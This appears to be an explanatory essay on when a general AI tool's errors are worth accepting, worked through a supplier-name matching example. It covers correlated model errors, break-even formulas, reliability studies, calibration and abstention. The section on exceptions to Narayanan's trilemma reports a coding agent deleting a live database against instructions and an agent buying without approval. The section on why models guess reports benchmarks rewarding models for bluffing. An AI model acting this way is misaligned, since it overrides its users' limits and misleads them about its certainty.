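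Part of this overlap may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer would attract people too. But Kim and colleagues also found more agreement between models from the same company or with the same basic design. Accurate models made especially similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. If this pattern continues, a second model's opinion will be less useful as models improve, although there will also be fewer errors to catch.

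The overlap also matters when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it couldn't recognise right answers to questions it got wrong.

More recent tests show that a vote may add little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a user could not tell which. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges and found that the best panel of three scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points more than the best judge alone. Letting the judges debate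 gave worse results than using the strongest one alone.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if a shared factor influences all the models' errors, the error rate of a majority vote can't fall below a certain floor. If each model is right 95% of the time, the paper's formula gives a floor of 1% when the correlation in the underlying scores is 0.5, and 3.3% when it is 0.8.

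Voting can still help despite these results, as the million-step puzzle showed. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) combined three models of different designs to judge how well products fit a shopper's search. Two of them disagreed on 14.2% of examples, and voting corrected some of the individual models' errors. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that errors in mixed groups of models overlapped little enough for voting to help, although the errors can't be fully independent because the models share training data.

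Users can measure how much the tools' errors overlap before relying on their agreement. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used the votes of 28 models on four tasks to work out how many models should have to agree, depending on whether a false acceptance or a false rejection is worse. The registry company could run several matchers on the 300 names from its audit and count how often they agree on a wrong company. If they often do, different information, such as the supplier's address or bank details, may well catch more errors than another program that compares names.

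## The case for generality

Besides matching supplier names, the company may have to sort complaints, find renewal dates in old contracts and look for duplicate invoices. A language model can attempt all of these tasks, while the lookup by registration number only matches suppliers. Generality is the range of tasks one tool can do without anyone rebuilding it for each. Some people value generality enough to accept errors they can't predict.

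### Brittleness

Expert systems, which apply rules drawn from specialists' knowledge, were the main commercial form of AI in the 1980s. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, estimated that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules were enough to perform many useful tasks competently. But such a program became useless as soon as a problem fell outside its subject. In their example, a program for diagnosing skin diseases might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles.

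People also do worse outside their own field, but they have more general knowledge to fall back on. An engineer repairing an unfamiliar circuit can apply general electronics, think of other products by the same manufacturer, or switch it off and on. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed that programs would need similar layers of general knowledge to cope with unexpected situations. They called this the Breadth Hypothesis and admitted that they had less evidence for it than for the value of specialised knowledge.

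That evidence included Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules. One compound had almost 43 million conceivable structures. Several kinds of chemical knowledge cut these to about a million, and rules for interpreting one type of measurement left a single candidate. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that "generality is not enough". Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) likewise thought that expert systems often succeeded because of their narrow focus. The case for breadth therefore depends on how many inputs arrive that a specialised system can't handle.

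In the registry example, the lookup also fails abruptly, on 4,000 of the 10,000 names, but it returns nothing, so the clerk knows to take over. The skin program fails silently because nobody gave it a way to recognise that a car is not a patient. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, blamed brittleness on problems that a program's builders had not foreseen. The lookup can meet such problems too, for example when a supplier enters its parent company's registration number.

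Lenat tried to write down general knowledge by hand in a project called Cyc, which had taken 35 years, 2,000 person-years and $200 million by the time of Lenat (2019). Language models instead get their breadth from huge amounts of text, and would probably attribute the car's spots to rust. They still fail at some tasks, but these are scattered among the tasks they do well, as in Gans's model, rather than grouped beyond a clear boundary. The user gets usable answers to many more inputs but finds it harder to tell where the tool stops working.

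### Jobs too small to automate

The registry rule has to handle 480 names to save as much time as it took to build. It covers 60% of names, so it is worth building only for a list of more than 800.

Suppose the company has 50 jobs of 200 names each, with each job's records in a different format. There are still 10,000 names, but each job needs its own rule. Building the rules and matching the leftovers by hand would take 140,000 minutes, almost three times as long as having the clerk match every name. If the matcher is still wrong on 5% of the names, accepting all its answers loses 15,000 minutes, the same as for one long list.

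Many organisations have a long list of small jobs. In *The Long Tail of Business Processes*, Janiesch describes a medium-sized firm with 235 processes important enough to have someone in charge. Traditional management methods would deal with a handful at a time. The other 95% get too little attention because improving them would cost too much for the return.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much fixed costs matter in computer vision, where software interprets images. It combines data on 420 tasks with a model of what it costs to train software to the accuracy each task requires. If every firm had to develop its own system for each task, it would be worth automating only 10.8% of the work such software could do, measured by pay. If all firms in the same narrow industry shared a system, the figure would be 96.7%, and if the whole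 economy shared one, it would be 99.6%.

These figures come from a model, not from observed adoption, and each shared system still does only one task. They illustrate the benefit of spreading the cost of development over many firms. A general tool also spreads that cost over many tasks. Similar reasoning affects what organisations build. Fortune (2025) reports that the hospital group Mass General Brigham prefers to buy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in other software) and to build its own only where vendors leave gaps.

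Li and colleagues also found that near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than good accuracy. A firm that develops its own system may therefore do best to stop at good accuracy and have people do the remaining work. The price of running a general model seems to matter less. Anthropic (2025) found that businesses used its Claude models much more for computing and mathematical tasks than for sales tasks, even though the computing and mathematical tasks cost over 50% more.

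### Tasks without a specification

For some jobs, more time and money would not produce an exact method, because nobody can state the rules. Wladawsky-Berger (2014) quotes the economist David Autor's view that computers can't do many familiar tasks "because we don't know the rules". Autor calls this Polanyi's paradox and describes machine learning as an attempt to overcome it by inferring the rules from human examples. The essay *Software 2.0* similarly argues that for many real problems, collecting examples of the right behaviour is much easier than writing the program.

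Company names, for example, are hard to match with simple rules. *Fast Record Linkage for Company Entities* (2019) notes that Wächter, Wachter and Waechter are three different companies, while "IBM Zurich Research Lab" and "IBM Research Zurich" are the same one. A rule that ignores accents would merge Wächter with Wachter, and a rule that requires identical names would miss the IBM match. In *CompanyName2Vec* (2022), a comparison that counts shared letters matched "Pepsi - New York" with the insurer New York Life instead of PepsiCo. Each rule computes a proxy, which is easier to define than being the same company and usually goes along with it.

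The right answer also depends on the purpose. *Presenting Terrorizer* (2024) describes a program that standardizes the names of patent owners, such as Hitachi, which appears in 424 variants. The program treats BASF's companies in China, Australia, Belgium and Spain as one firm. This is sensible for counting BASF's patents, but it would be a mistake when paying invoices, because money owed to the Australian company could go to the Spanish one.

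A buyer that wants to total its spending with a corporate group needs to connect companies whose names may have nothing in common. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, gives the example of HEICO, which owns Blue Aerospace, a link nobody could discover by comparing the names. On records of US government suppliers, the best of five matchers found every link between companies with identical names, but only 4.2% of links between companies whose names shared no distinctive word.

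The buyer could instead look up the parent company that each supplier declared to the government. That lookup is exact, but a declared parent is also a proxy for the real one. Gupta compared two official sources based on the same registrations. They listed substantially different parents for 18.5% of the 248 suppliers that had a parent in both. Some companies had changed owners, some records had not been updated after a takeover, and some records were wrong.

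General tools have the same problem, since Gupta's matchers failed because they lacked information, not flexibility. A language model's training data may cover the HEICO takeover, but it may also name an owner that has since sold the company. With a language model, though, a user can say in ordinary words whether to count subsidiaries separately, without writing a new program. The user still has to decide, and if the clerk who audits the answers uses a different definition of "same company", the audit will count correct matches as errors and miss some real errors.

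### Skills and improvements that carry over

Someone who has learned to give a language model clear instructions and ask for evidence can use the same skill on contracts, complaints and supplier names. Learning takes time. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) mentions spending about ten hours a week learning new topics and experimenting with new ways of working. If a clerk spent ten hours learning to use the matcher and then used it for 50 jobs, the learning would average 12 minutes per job, compared with 2,400 minutes per job to build a rule for each.

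Improvements to the tool can also help with many jobs at once, whereas a better lookup rule for one format doesn't help with the other 49. If a new version made half as many errors on every job, the company would save 7,500 minutes on the supplier list without doing anything, and would save time on its other jobs too.

But a new version rarely improves everything equally. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models were often less consistent between runs than smaller ones, though better calibrated. Knowledge of where a tool fails also carries over to other tasks less well than skill in using it. A clerk who knows that the matcher confuses firms with similar names still knows little about which contract dates it will get wrong.

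### The break-even formula

These advantages have to be weighed against the cost of errors. Suppose a job has N inputs, the tool's average error rate is e, and each undetected error costs L. The exact method costs B to build and has scope s, and each input outside its scope costs c to handle by hand. Accepting all the tool's answers then costs N · e · L on average, while the exact route costs B plus N(1 − s)c. Unchecked use is cheaper when

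N · e · L < B + N(1 − s)c.

Dividing both sides by N · e gives the highest error cost at which the tool still wins:

L < [B/N + (1 − s)c] / e.

For the list of 10,000 names, the build time is 0.24 minutes per name, and the clerk's work on the leftovers averages 2 minutes per name. Dividing the sum, 2.24, by the error rate of 0.05 gives a limit of 44.8 minutes per error. An error takes up 30 minutes in the example, which is below the limit, so the matcher is the better choice. For a one-off batch of 200 names, the build time is 12 minutes per name, and the limit rises to 280 minutes.

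| Names on the list | Rule, then clerk (minutes) | Clerk alone (minutes) | Matcher beats rule and clerk if an error costs less than | Matcher beats clerk alone if an error costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,800 | 1,000 | 280 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 800 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 2,400 | 7,200 | 12,000 | 60 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 10,000 | 22,400 | 50,000 | 45 minutes | 100 minutes |
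| 100,000 | 202,400 | 500,000 | 40 minutes | 100 minutes |

The 280-minute figure makes the matcher look better than it is, because nobody would build a rule for 200 names. The clerk could match them all in 1,000 minutes, so the matcher takes the least time only if each error adds less than 100 minutes. On very long lists, the time spent building the rule hardly matters, and this limit approaches 40 minutes. If each error adds 30 minutes, the matcher therefore takes less time than both alternatives on a list of any length.

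Sharing can help exact methods as well. If 100 companies with records in the same format split the work on the rule equally, each would spend 24 minutes on it, and the limit for a batch of 200 names would fall from 280 minutes to about 42. The argument from setup time is therefore strongest for small jobs that are specific to one organisation. The formula also leaves out the option of applying the rule first and using the matcher on the cases it doesn't resolve, which can take less time than either method alone.

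#### When the error rate is uncertain

The audit of 300 names put the matcher's error rate between 3% and 8%. For the full list, the most time each error can take before the exact route becomes the better choice is therefore between 28 minutes (at 8%) and 75 minutes (at 3%). If each error takes 30 minutes, the matcher is better than the exact route as long as its error rate is below 7.5%. The audit's range extends slightly above that, so it doesn't quite settle which one to use.

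| True error rate | Time lost to errors (minutes) | Compared with 22,400 minutes for the exact route |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9,000 | saves 13,400 |
| 5% | 15,000 | saves 7,400 |
| 8% | 24,000 | loses 1,600 |

The time lost rises in proportion to the error rate, so a company that wants to lose the least time on average can use its best estimate of 5% and accept the matcher's answers. A company that must avoid being worse off at any error rate in the range should accept them only if an error wastes less than 28 minutes. Auditing another 300 names wouldn't be worthwhile, because it would take the clerk 1,500 minutes, almost as much time as the company could lose at the top of the range.

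This range accounts only for chance in choosing the sample. If half of next year's names were hard, the error rate would be 21%, far outside the range, and the matcher would save time over the exact route only if each error took up less than about 11 minutes.

### Narayanan's trilemma

Narayanan argues that, for now, an AI agent can have any two of these properties but not all three: general-purpose, automated, and used where the stakes are high. A coding assistant whose work an engineer reviews is general-purpose and may do high-stakes work, but it isn't fully automated. The lookup by registration number can direct large payments automatically, but it does nothing else. A chatbot that recommends wine is general-purpose and automated, but its mistakes do little harm.

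The break-even formula shows why the three are hard to combine. Higher stakes mean a larger L, so the tool needs a lower error rate. If a misdirected payment meant a loss of 500 minutes, the matcher would have to be wrong on fewer than 0.45% of the 10,000 names to beat the exact route, so being right 99% of the time would not be enough. The trilemma therefore depends on how reliable general tools currently are, and it would no longer hold for a given job if the error rate fell far enough.

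High stakes also make the average loss from an error hard to estimate. Suppose that 999 errors in 1,000 lose the company 30 minutes each, but the other one sends a huge payment abroad and loses it 50,000 minutes. The average loss is then 80 minutes per error, well above the limit of 45. The company's audit found only 15 errors, and a sample that small has about a 1.5% chance of including a disastrous one, so the company would probably judge the matcher worth using until the payment was lost. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare but severe failures.

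Their tests support the claim that reliability has lagged behind ability. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. Accuracy rose steeply over the period, but Narayanan, a co-author, puts the gain in reliability at only five or ten percentage points. Models often failed a task they had completed on another run, and some did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. However, the newest models broke fewer rules, and most violations were not severe. The overall score depends on how the researchers chose to weight its parts, and two sets of tasks can't represent everything agents do.

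Narayanan points out that two agents with 70% accuracy can be very different. One might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, while the other has a 30% chance of failing on any task. The first could do high-stakes work unsupervised, but only on tasks where someone had established that it worked, so the organisation would give up some of the agent's generality.

#### Looking for exceptions

A deployed agent that had all three properties and worked well would refute the trilemma. Some agents that came close to combining them have failed. Rabanser and colleagues list Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a company's live database against instructions, OpenAI's Operator, which bought something without the user's approval, and a New York City chatbot that advised businesses to break the law. These cases show that organisations will deploy such systems, but three well-known failures are little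 evidence of how often similar systems succeed.

Hospitals are an obvious place to look for a success because they have high stakes and many different tasks. But in Fortune's report, Rakesh Jain of Mass General Brigham says the stakes in healthcare make human oversight critical. Self-driving cars are automated and the stakes are high, but their systems aren't general-purpose.

Formal proof is the clearest partial exception. General-purpose AI agents rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean. Many important programs rely on compression, and Lean's kernel checked the central proof automatically. But formal proof doesn't help with a task that nobody can fully specify, like matching company names.

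Developers can also build a product for one task around a general model. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra describes narrow products with a lot of extra code for unusual cases. Such a product isn't general-purpose, so it doesn't break the trilemma, but its makers save much of the cost of building a system from scratch. Insurance could make some high-stakes uses acceptable by protecting a company from a single ruinous error. It wouldn't lower the average cost of errors, since an insurer has to charge at least what it expects to pay out.

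Narayanan told Cotra in 2025 that an agent reliable enough to do someone's shopping or plan a wedding would be very convincing evidence against his view, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. At the time, he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would produce one. Agents have become much more capable since, but the weakness he described still appeared in the later reliability tests.

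### A thin record on each task

A tool built for one job accumulates a long record on that job, but a general tool may have almost no record on the task at hand, even if its overall record is long. Narayanan says that each advance in a general model requires new evaluations in law, journalism and every other field that uses it, and that this work doesn't scale.

Even researchers' tests can include few examples of a particular kind of task. The airline test originally had 50 tasks, but Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 because the other 24 contained errors. If an agent failed 2 of those 26, its true failure rate on similar tasks could be from about 1% to 25%.

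For low-stakes jobs, though, a short record may be enough. For one of its 50 small jobs, the company only has to know that the matcher's error rate is below the 17% cut-off, not whether it is 3% or 8%. If the clerk matches 40 randomly chosen names and finds that the matcher got two wrong, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 15%. The check takes 200 minutes, and if the true rate is 5%, errors on the remaining 160 names lose another 240 minutes on average.

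Doing this for all 50 jobs would take 22,000 minutes, compared with 50,000 for the clerk alone and 140,000 with a separate rule for each job. The company would have to repeat the checks whenever the vendor changed the matcher, and after a dozen checks of the same job, the clerk would have spent as much time as it takes to build a rule. A general tool therefore also requires a fixed amount of time for each task, but much less than a separate rule does if the task is short-lived and the errors do little harm.

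This reply fails when the stakes are high. If the company could tolerate an error rate of only 0.45%, a batch of 200 names would be too small to show that the matcher was good enough. The clerk would have to match more than 660 names without finding an error to be 95% confident that it was.

### Faults that reach every user

A general tool also has far more users than a rule built for one company, and its faults affect all of them. Suppose 100 companies pay the same supplier, and each uses a matcher that is wrong on 5% of names. If the matchers make independent errors, about five companies will misdirect a payment. If all the companies use the same matcher, there is a 95% chance that none will misdirect a payment and a 5% chance that all 100 will. The average is five in both cases, but a supplier can survive five late payments more easily than 100.

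The break-even formula leaves out this extra harm because each company counts only the cost of its own errors. An attacker can exploit the same weakness, since a company name that produces a wrong match for one customer will produce one for every customer. Changing vendors may not help much, because language models from different developers often make the same mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues also found that the leading developers' models had similar reliability scores.

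A shared tool also lets its users share repairs. If one of the 100 companies notices the misdirected payment and reports it, the vendor can add the supplier to a list of corrections and protect the other 99. With 100 separate rules, each company would have to find and fix its own mistakes. But sharing repairs limits the damage only if someone notices the error quickly, and silent failures can last for months. Companies could avoid the worst losses from a shared fault by using the registration number for their largest payments and the matcher for the rest.

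## Whether failures can be foreseen on a single input

A company that accepts some of the matcher's answers and gives the other names to the clerk needs to tell which answers are likely to be wrong. People who would rather check every answer, or use exact methods, doubt that it can do so reliably. Part of the disagreement is mathematical, because statisticians have proved limits on what anyone can learn about the chance of error on a single input. The rest is about how well people and programs predict the failures of real models.

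### What more data can't establish

Suppose the clerk has marked the matcher's answers right or wrong for a large random sample of names. The company wants to use these results to calculate an interval for each new name's true error rate, such as 2% to 8%. The intervals should contain the true rate for at least 90% of new names. The company would rather not assume anything about which names cause errors, since a false assumption could make the intervals wrong.

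Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that when no input occurs twice, such intervals have a minimum average width that a larger sample doesn't reduce. The theorem covers any outcome with two possible values, here a right or wrong answer.

Three imaginary supplier lists show why. On the first, the matcher has a 5% chance of being wrong about each name. On the second, it is certain to be wrong about 5% of the names, scattered without pattern, and certain to be right about the rest. On the third, half the names, again scattered without pattern, each have a 10% chance of error, and the other half have none. If each name occurs only once, an audit of any of these lists finds 5% errors and no pattern, so the company can't tell which list it has. An interval of 0% to 5% for a name's chance of error would be correct for every name on the first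 list and 95% of names on the second, but only half the names on the third.

More lists like the third give the minimum width. Let s be an error rate above 5%, and suppose that a share 0.05/s of the names have this rate while the rest have none. The average is again 5%. Even if the company's intervals always include 0, and so are correct for every name without errors, they must include s with some probability f(s) such that

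(1 − 0.05/s) + (0.05/s) · f(s) ≥ 0.9,

which simplifies to f(s) ≥ 1 − 2s. Barber's proof also covers rates below 5%. The average width is the area under f(s), which is at least that of a triangle with base 0.5 and height 1. The intervals must therefore be at least 25 percentage points wide on average.

In general, if every name has the same error rate t, no higher than 50%, and the intervals may be wrong for a share α of names, the minimum is t/(2α) when α is between t and 50%, and 1 − α/(2t) when α is below t.

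| True error rate of every name | Minimum width, correct for 90% of names | Correct for 95% | Correct for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 points | 10 points | 50 points |
| 5% | 25 points | 50 points | 90 points |
| 20% | 75 points | 88 points | 98 points |
| 50% | 90 points | 95 points | 99 points |

Barber also describes a method whose intervals approach this minimum. If every name has a 5% error rate, the ideal version gives each name an interval from 0% to a random point between 0% and 50%. A third of the names, picked purely by chance, would get intervals entirely below the 17% cut-off.

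Despite the theorem, a confidence score may predict the matcher's errors well if they follow a pattern. But nobody can guarantee narrow intervals for individual error rates without assuming something about that pattern. If a name recurs, the company can count the matcher's errors on it, but by then the clerk has already matched the name and the company no longer needs the matcher's answer.

Conformal prediction has a similar limit, since its guarantees apply only on average over inputs. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Without assumptions about the distribution of the data, a method can guarantee ranges that are right 95% of the time for each patient only if those ranges are infinitely wide on average.

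A weaker guarantee would be to be right for 95% of every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A tool that is right for 99.5% of all patients meets it, because even if all the mistakes fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better. To give the same guarantee for every group that makes up at least 1% of the supplier list, the company would need candidate lists that contain the right company 99.95% of the time. It would have to audit at least 1,999 names before the conformal procedure could leave any company off a list.

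### What assumptions and groups add

If similar inputs have similar error rates, a user can estimate the rate for a new input from its nearest neighbours in the audit. Barber cites the standard result that the typical error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2 + d)), where n is the number of audited inputs and d is the number of features describing each one. Halving the estimate's error therefore takes 8 times as much data with one feature and 4,096 times as much with ten. If the error rate follows a simple formula with a few unknown constants, such as logistic regression, halving the estimate's error takes about 4 times as much data.

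Either assumption may be false. A name that five companies share can differ by one letter from a name that belongs to only one, so two names that look alike may have very different error rates. A user who relies on a false assumption may not notice the mistake, because the calculation gives an equally precise estimate whether or not the assumption is true.

Another approach is to promise less. The promise about every large group is so hard to meet because it includes groups that nobody could describe. Barber and colleagues show that a modified conformal method can work if the company restricts the groups in advance, for example to sets of similar inputs. The guarantee becomes harder to meet as the collection of groups becomes more complicated.

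Multicalibration applies the same idea to confidence scores. It requires the scores to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. For example, if the matcher reported 95% confidence for every name, its scores would be calibrated over the whole list. But they wouldn't be multicalibrated for easy and hard names, because the matcher is right on 99% of the easy names and 59% of the hard ones.

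To fix this, a program looks for a group in which answers with the same score are right more or less often than the score implies. It corrects the scores in that group and repeats the search. Each correction reduces the average squared difference between scores and outcomes, which can't fall below zero, so the process eventually stops. Each group still needs enough audited names to measure its error rate.

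Multicalibration partly solves the reference class problem. When the company assesses Harlow Tools, it doesn't have to choose between the error rates for Scottish suppliers and for toolmakers, because the scores can be right on average for both classes. But Harlow Tools is the only Scottish toolmaker on a long list, so its own score could have almost any value without changing either average much.

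These results leave the company free to use a confidence score, but how well such scores work is a matter for experiment.

### Whether agents know when they have failed

Researchers often measure discrimination with a number called AUROC. If we pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, it is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence score, counting ties as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ones give 1. For the first matcher in the registry example, the flags and scores described earlier have these values:

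| How the company picks names for the clerk | AUROC | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts every answer | 0.50 | 15,000 |
| Poor flag (half the hard names, a tenth of the easy ones) | 0.65 | 15,580 |
| Perfect flag for hard names | 0.88 | 7,700 |
| Confidence scores, with a threshold of 70 | 0.91 | 8,300 |

The scores have a higher AUROC than the perfect flag but save less time, because AUROC takes every possible threshold into account and the company uses only one.

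Rabanser and colleagues measured discrimination and calibration in 15 models. They ran each task five times and asked the agent after each run to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Some more elaborate ways of estimating confidence need internal calculations that users of commercial models usually can't see, and others need a separate predictor trained on examples with known answers.

Recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, had become noticeably better at calibration, which is estimating how often they succeed. Discrimination, which is predicting which tasks they will fail, had not improved noticeably on GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks, and it was worse in some of the newest models.

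Accepting only the most confident answers would have raised accuracy on GAIA modestly for most models, and more for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On the airline customer service tasks, discrimination had generally improved in newer models, but for most models, selecting answers by confidence was still no better than picking at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gained, and only modestly.

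The airline result is weak evidence because it comes from only 26 tasks, and on so few a moderately useful score could easily look like chance. Flawed tasks can also make agents look worse than they are, since an agent that is confident and right appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Leaving out the flawed airline tasks improved predictability more than it improved any other aspect of reliability. The study also used only one software setup for each set of tasks, and another might have produced different results.

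The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All three developers have since released newer ones, so the results may understate what current models can do.

High accuracy could also make discrimination less important. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in principle in *New Paper*, a post on an earlier draft, but think that unsupervised high-stakes work would require accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. Low-stakes work can be done with much lower accuracy. If the matcher were wrong on only 0.5% of supplier names, errors would waste 1,500 minutes in total, which is the most that even a perfect flag could save.

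### Failures that depend on the run or the wording

Some failures are impossible to predict from the input because they don't happen every time. Rabanser and colleagues give each task a consistency score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in four out of five runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three out of five scores 0.04. All the models had low average scores, even though the researchers set adjustable randomness to zero wherever they could.

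This limits how well any prediction made before the run can do. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half its tasks and 50% of the time on the other half. Someone who knew both rates exactly, and which half each task belonged to, would predict success with an AUROC of only 0.74.

A user might run the agent several times and distrust answers that vary, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that this check can miss consistent mistakes. A more consistent model would therefore fail more predictably on the same inputs, but its mistakes would be harder to catch by running it again.

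An agent that does well on one wording of a task may also do worse on another that means the same thing. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to write five rephrasings of each task. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an airline request allows only a few sensible sequences of actions, so a small misreading does little harm, whereas on an open-ended task a small misreading can send the agent on a completely different search.

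### Differences between kinds of task

Some differences in reliability between types of task are easy to see. On November 18, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how its own researchers use coding agents. It estimates that, between August 1 and October 18, agents working without human help completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

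Agents also succeeded less often on longer tasks. In March, they completed 23% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 13% of those that would take four to eight. In October, the figures were 46% and 35%. OpenAI warns that part of the increase may come from researchers changing which tasks they give to agents. Researchers may also hand over only the easier monitoring jobs, which would affect the comparison between kinds of task.

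If half of all tasks were monitoring and half were writing serving code, predicting failure from the kind of task alone would give an AUROC of 0.77. A realistic mix would include many tasks with failure rates in between, so the AUROC would probably be lower. A researcher also can't tell from the category which monitoring tasks will be among the 21% that fail. The category is most useful for deciding where to check first, which requires no confidence score from the agent.

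### Why models guess

A model could warn its users by declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common tests reward guessing instead. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a chance p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to train models that guess.

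Suppose two models can each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the other 20 are multiple-choice questions with four options. The model that guesses on those 20 scores about 85 points, with about 15 wrong answers, while the model that abstains scores 80 with none. The first model ranks higher, although many users would prefer the second.

The remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. With a deduction of k points, guessing raises the expected score only if p is above k/(1 + k). If the deduction is five points, a model should answer only when it is at least 83% confident, which matches the 17% cut-off in the registry example. The guesser in the last paragraph would then score 10 points, and the other model would still score 80.

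Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives little. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, which also rewards models for bluffing. These arguments explain why a model might answer when it should decline, but they don't establish whether it could tell when to decline if developers rewarded it for doing so.

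*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes training a model to give up in return for a stated fraction of a point, between 0.2 and 0.8, with a sentence in the prompt that indicates the risk. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns none, a model offered 0.8 should answer only when it is at least 80% confident. This turns Chow's rule, which accepts an answer only if its expected loss is less than the loss from abstaining, into a training method. The method works only as well as the model can recognise its likely mistakes.

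### Tests of abstention

The researchers evaluate their method on AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets of questions that have no proper answer as posed. Some contain a false premise or leave out necessary information, while others concern something nobody knows. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), AbstentionBench found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, and the problem persists across model sizes and families.

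Newer models have the same weakness in robotics. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six models 6,069 pairs of images and instructions for a robot. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there, but only 2.6% of the time when it could refer to more than one object. Within the GPT 5.4 family, larger models did little better, and more reasoning reduced abstention. The paper suggests extra reasoning may help a model invent a workaround when it should decline.

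These tests measure only part of what the registry company needs. A supplier that isn't in the registry is like the missing object, and two firms with nearly the same name are like the ambiguous instruction. But many of the matcher's mistakes are on names that have one right answer. A model could recognise every impossible question and still not notice these mistakes. *PhantomBench* offers some evidence that the two abilities are related. It asks models about concepts that don't exist, and reports that their behaviour on these is a good predictor of their behaviour on rare but real concepts.

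### Separate models that predict failures

If a model's own confidence is a poor guide to its errors, another program may predict them better. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) tested this on deliberately corrupted inputs. Before a language model produces an answer, a simple formula (a linear probe) uses the numbers inside the model's first layer to estimate the chance that the model will fail. Across five models, the probe's AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.80, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

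When the researchers flagged the riskiest 10% of inputs, they caught between 16% and 33% of all failures, or 1.6 to 3.3 times as many as random flagging would. Between 58% and 77% of flagged inputs failed, partly because failures were common. The paper's figures imply that the models failed on at least 17% of all inputs. On the supplier list, the average error rate is 5%, so if a flag worked equally well there, between 8% and 17% of flagged names would be wrong. The cut-off is also about 17%, so the flag would at best break even.

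Such predictors may also learn something other than what their users need. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) studies programs that read the record of a coding agent's actions and predict whether the agent will fail. It breaks AUROC down into comparisons between one failed and one successful run. A predictor can rank a pair correctly because one task was harder, one model was weaker, or one run went badly. A company that uses a single agent gains nothing from a predictor that only recognises weak models, since every run would get the same score. If the company must choose between two attempts at the same task, a predictor that only recognises hard tasks won't help either.

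*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) compared how well four families of predictors, none of which run the code, work when the inputs change. Some predicted whether a program was correct, and others whether a model's verdict on the program was right. No predictor of whether the verdict was right transferred reliably from one set of test problems to another, though predictions of the program's correctness transferred better. Much of the predictors' signal came from the problem rather than the particular program, so according to the paper they are better suited to deciding which problems to check than to choosing between solutions.

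That may be enough for a user who wants to check selectively. The registry company only has to decide which names the clerk should match. But a predictor that worked on last year's names could fail on new ones, and nobody would notice unless the clerk also checked some names that the predictor had marked as safe.

### Measuring it on users' own inputs

Most of this evidence comes from tests that researchers designed. A user could settle the question for their own case by measuring how well errors can be told apart from correct answers on their own inputs, and measuring again after those inputs change.

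The company has time for this test. It would first record which names the flag marks, before anyone knows the right answers. The clerk would then match 100 randomly chosen flagged names and 100 unflagged ones without seeing the matcher's answers, which takes 1,000 minutes. If the matcher got 30 of the flagged names and 3 of the unflagged ones wrong, the likely ranges for the true error rates would be about 21% to 40% for flagged names and 1% to 9% for unflagged ones. The 17% cut-off lies between these ranges, so the flag would be worth using. Measuring the AUROC would take many more names. With only 15 errors in a sample of 300, a true value of 0.75 could easily appear as anything from 0.6 to 0.9.

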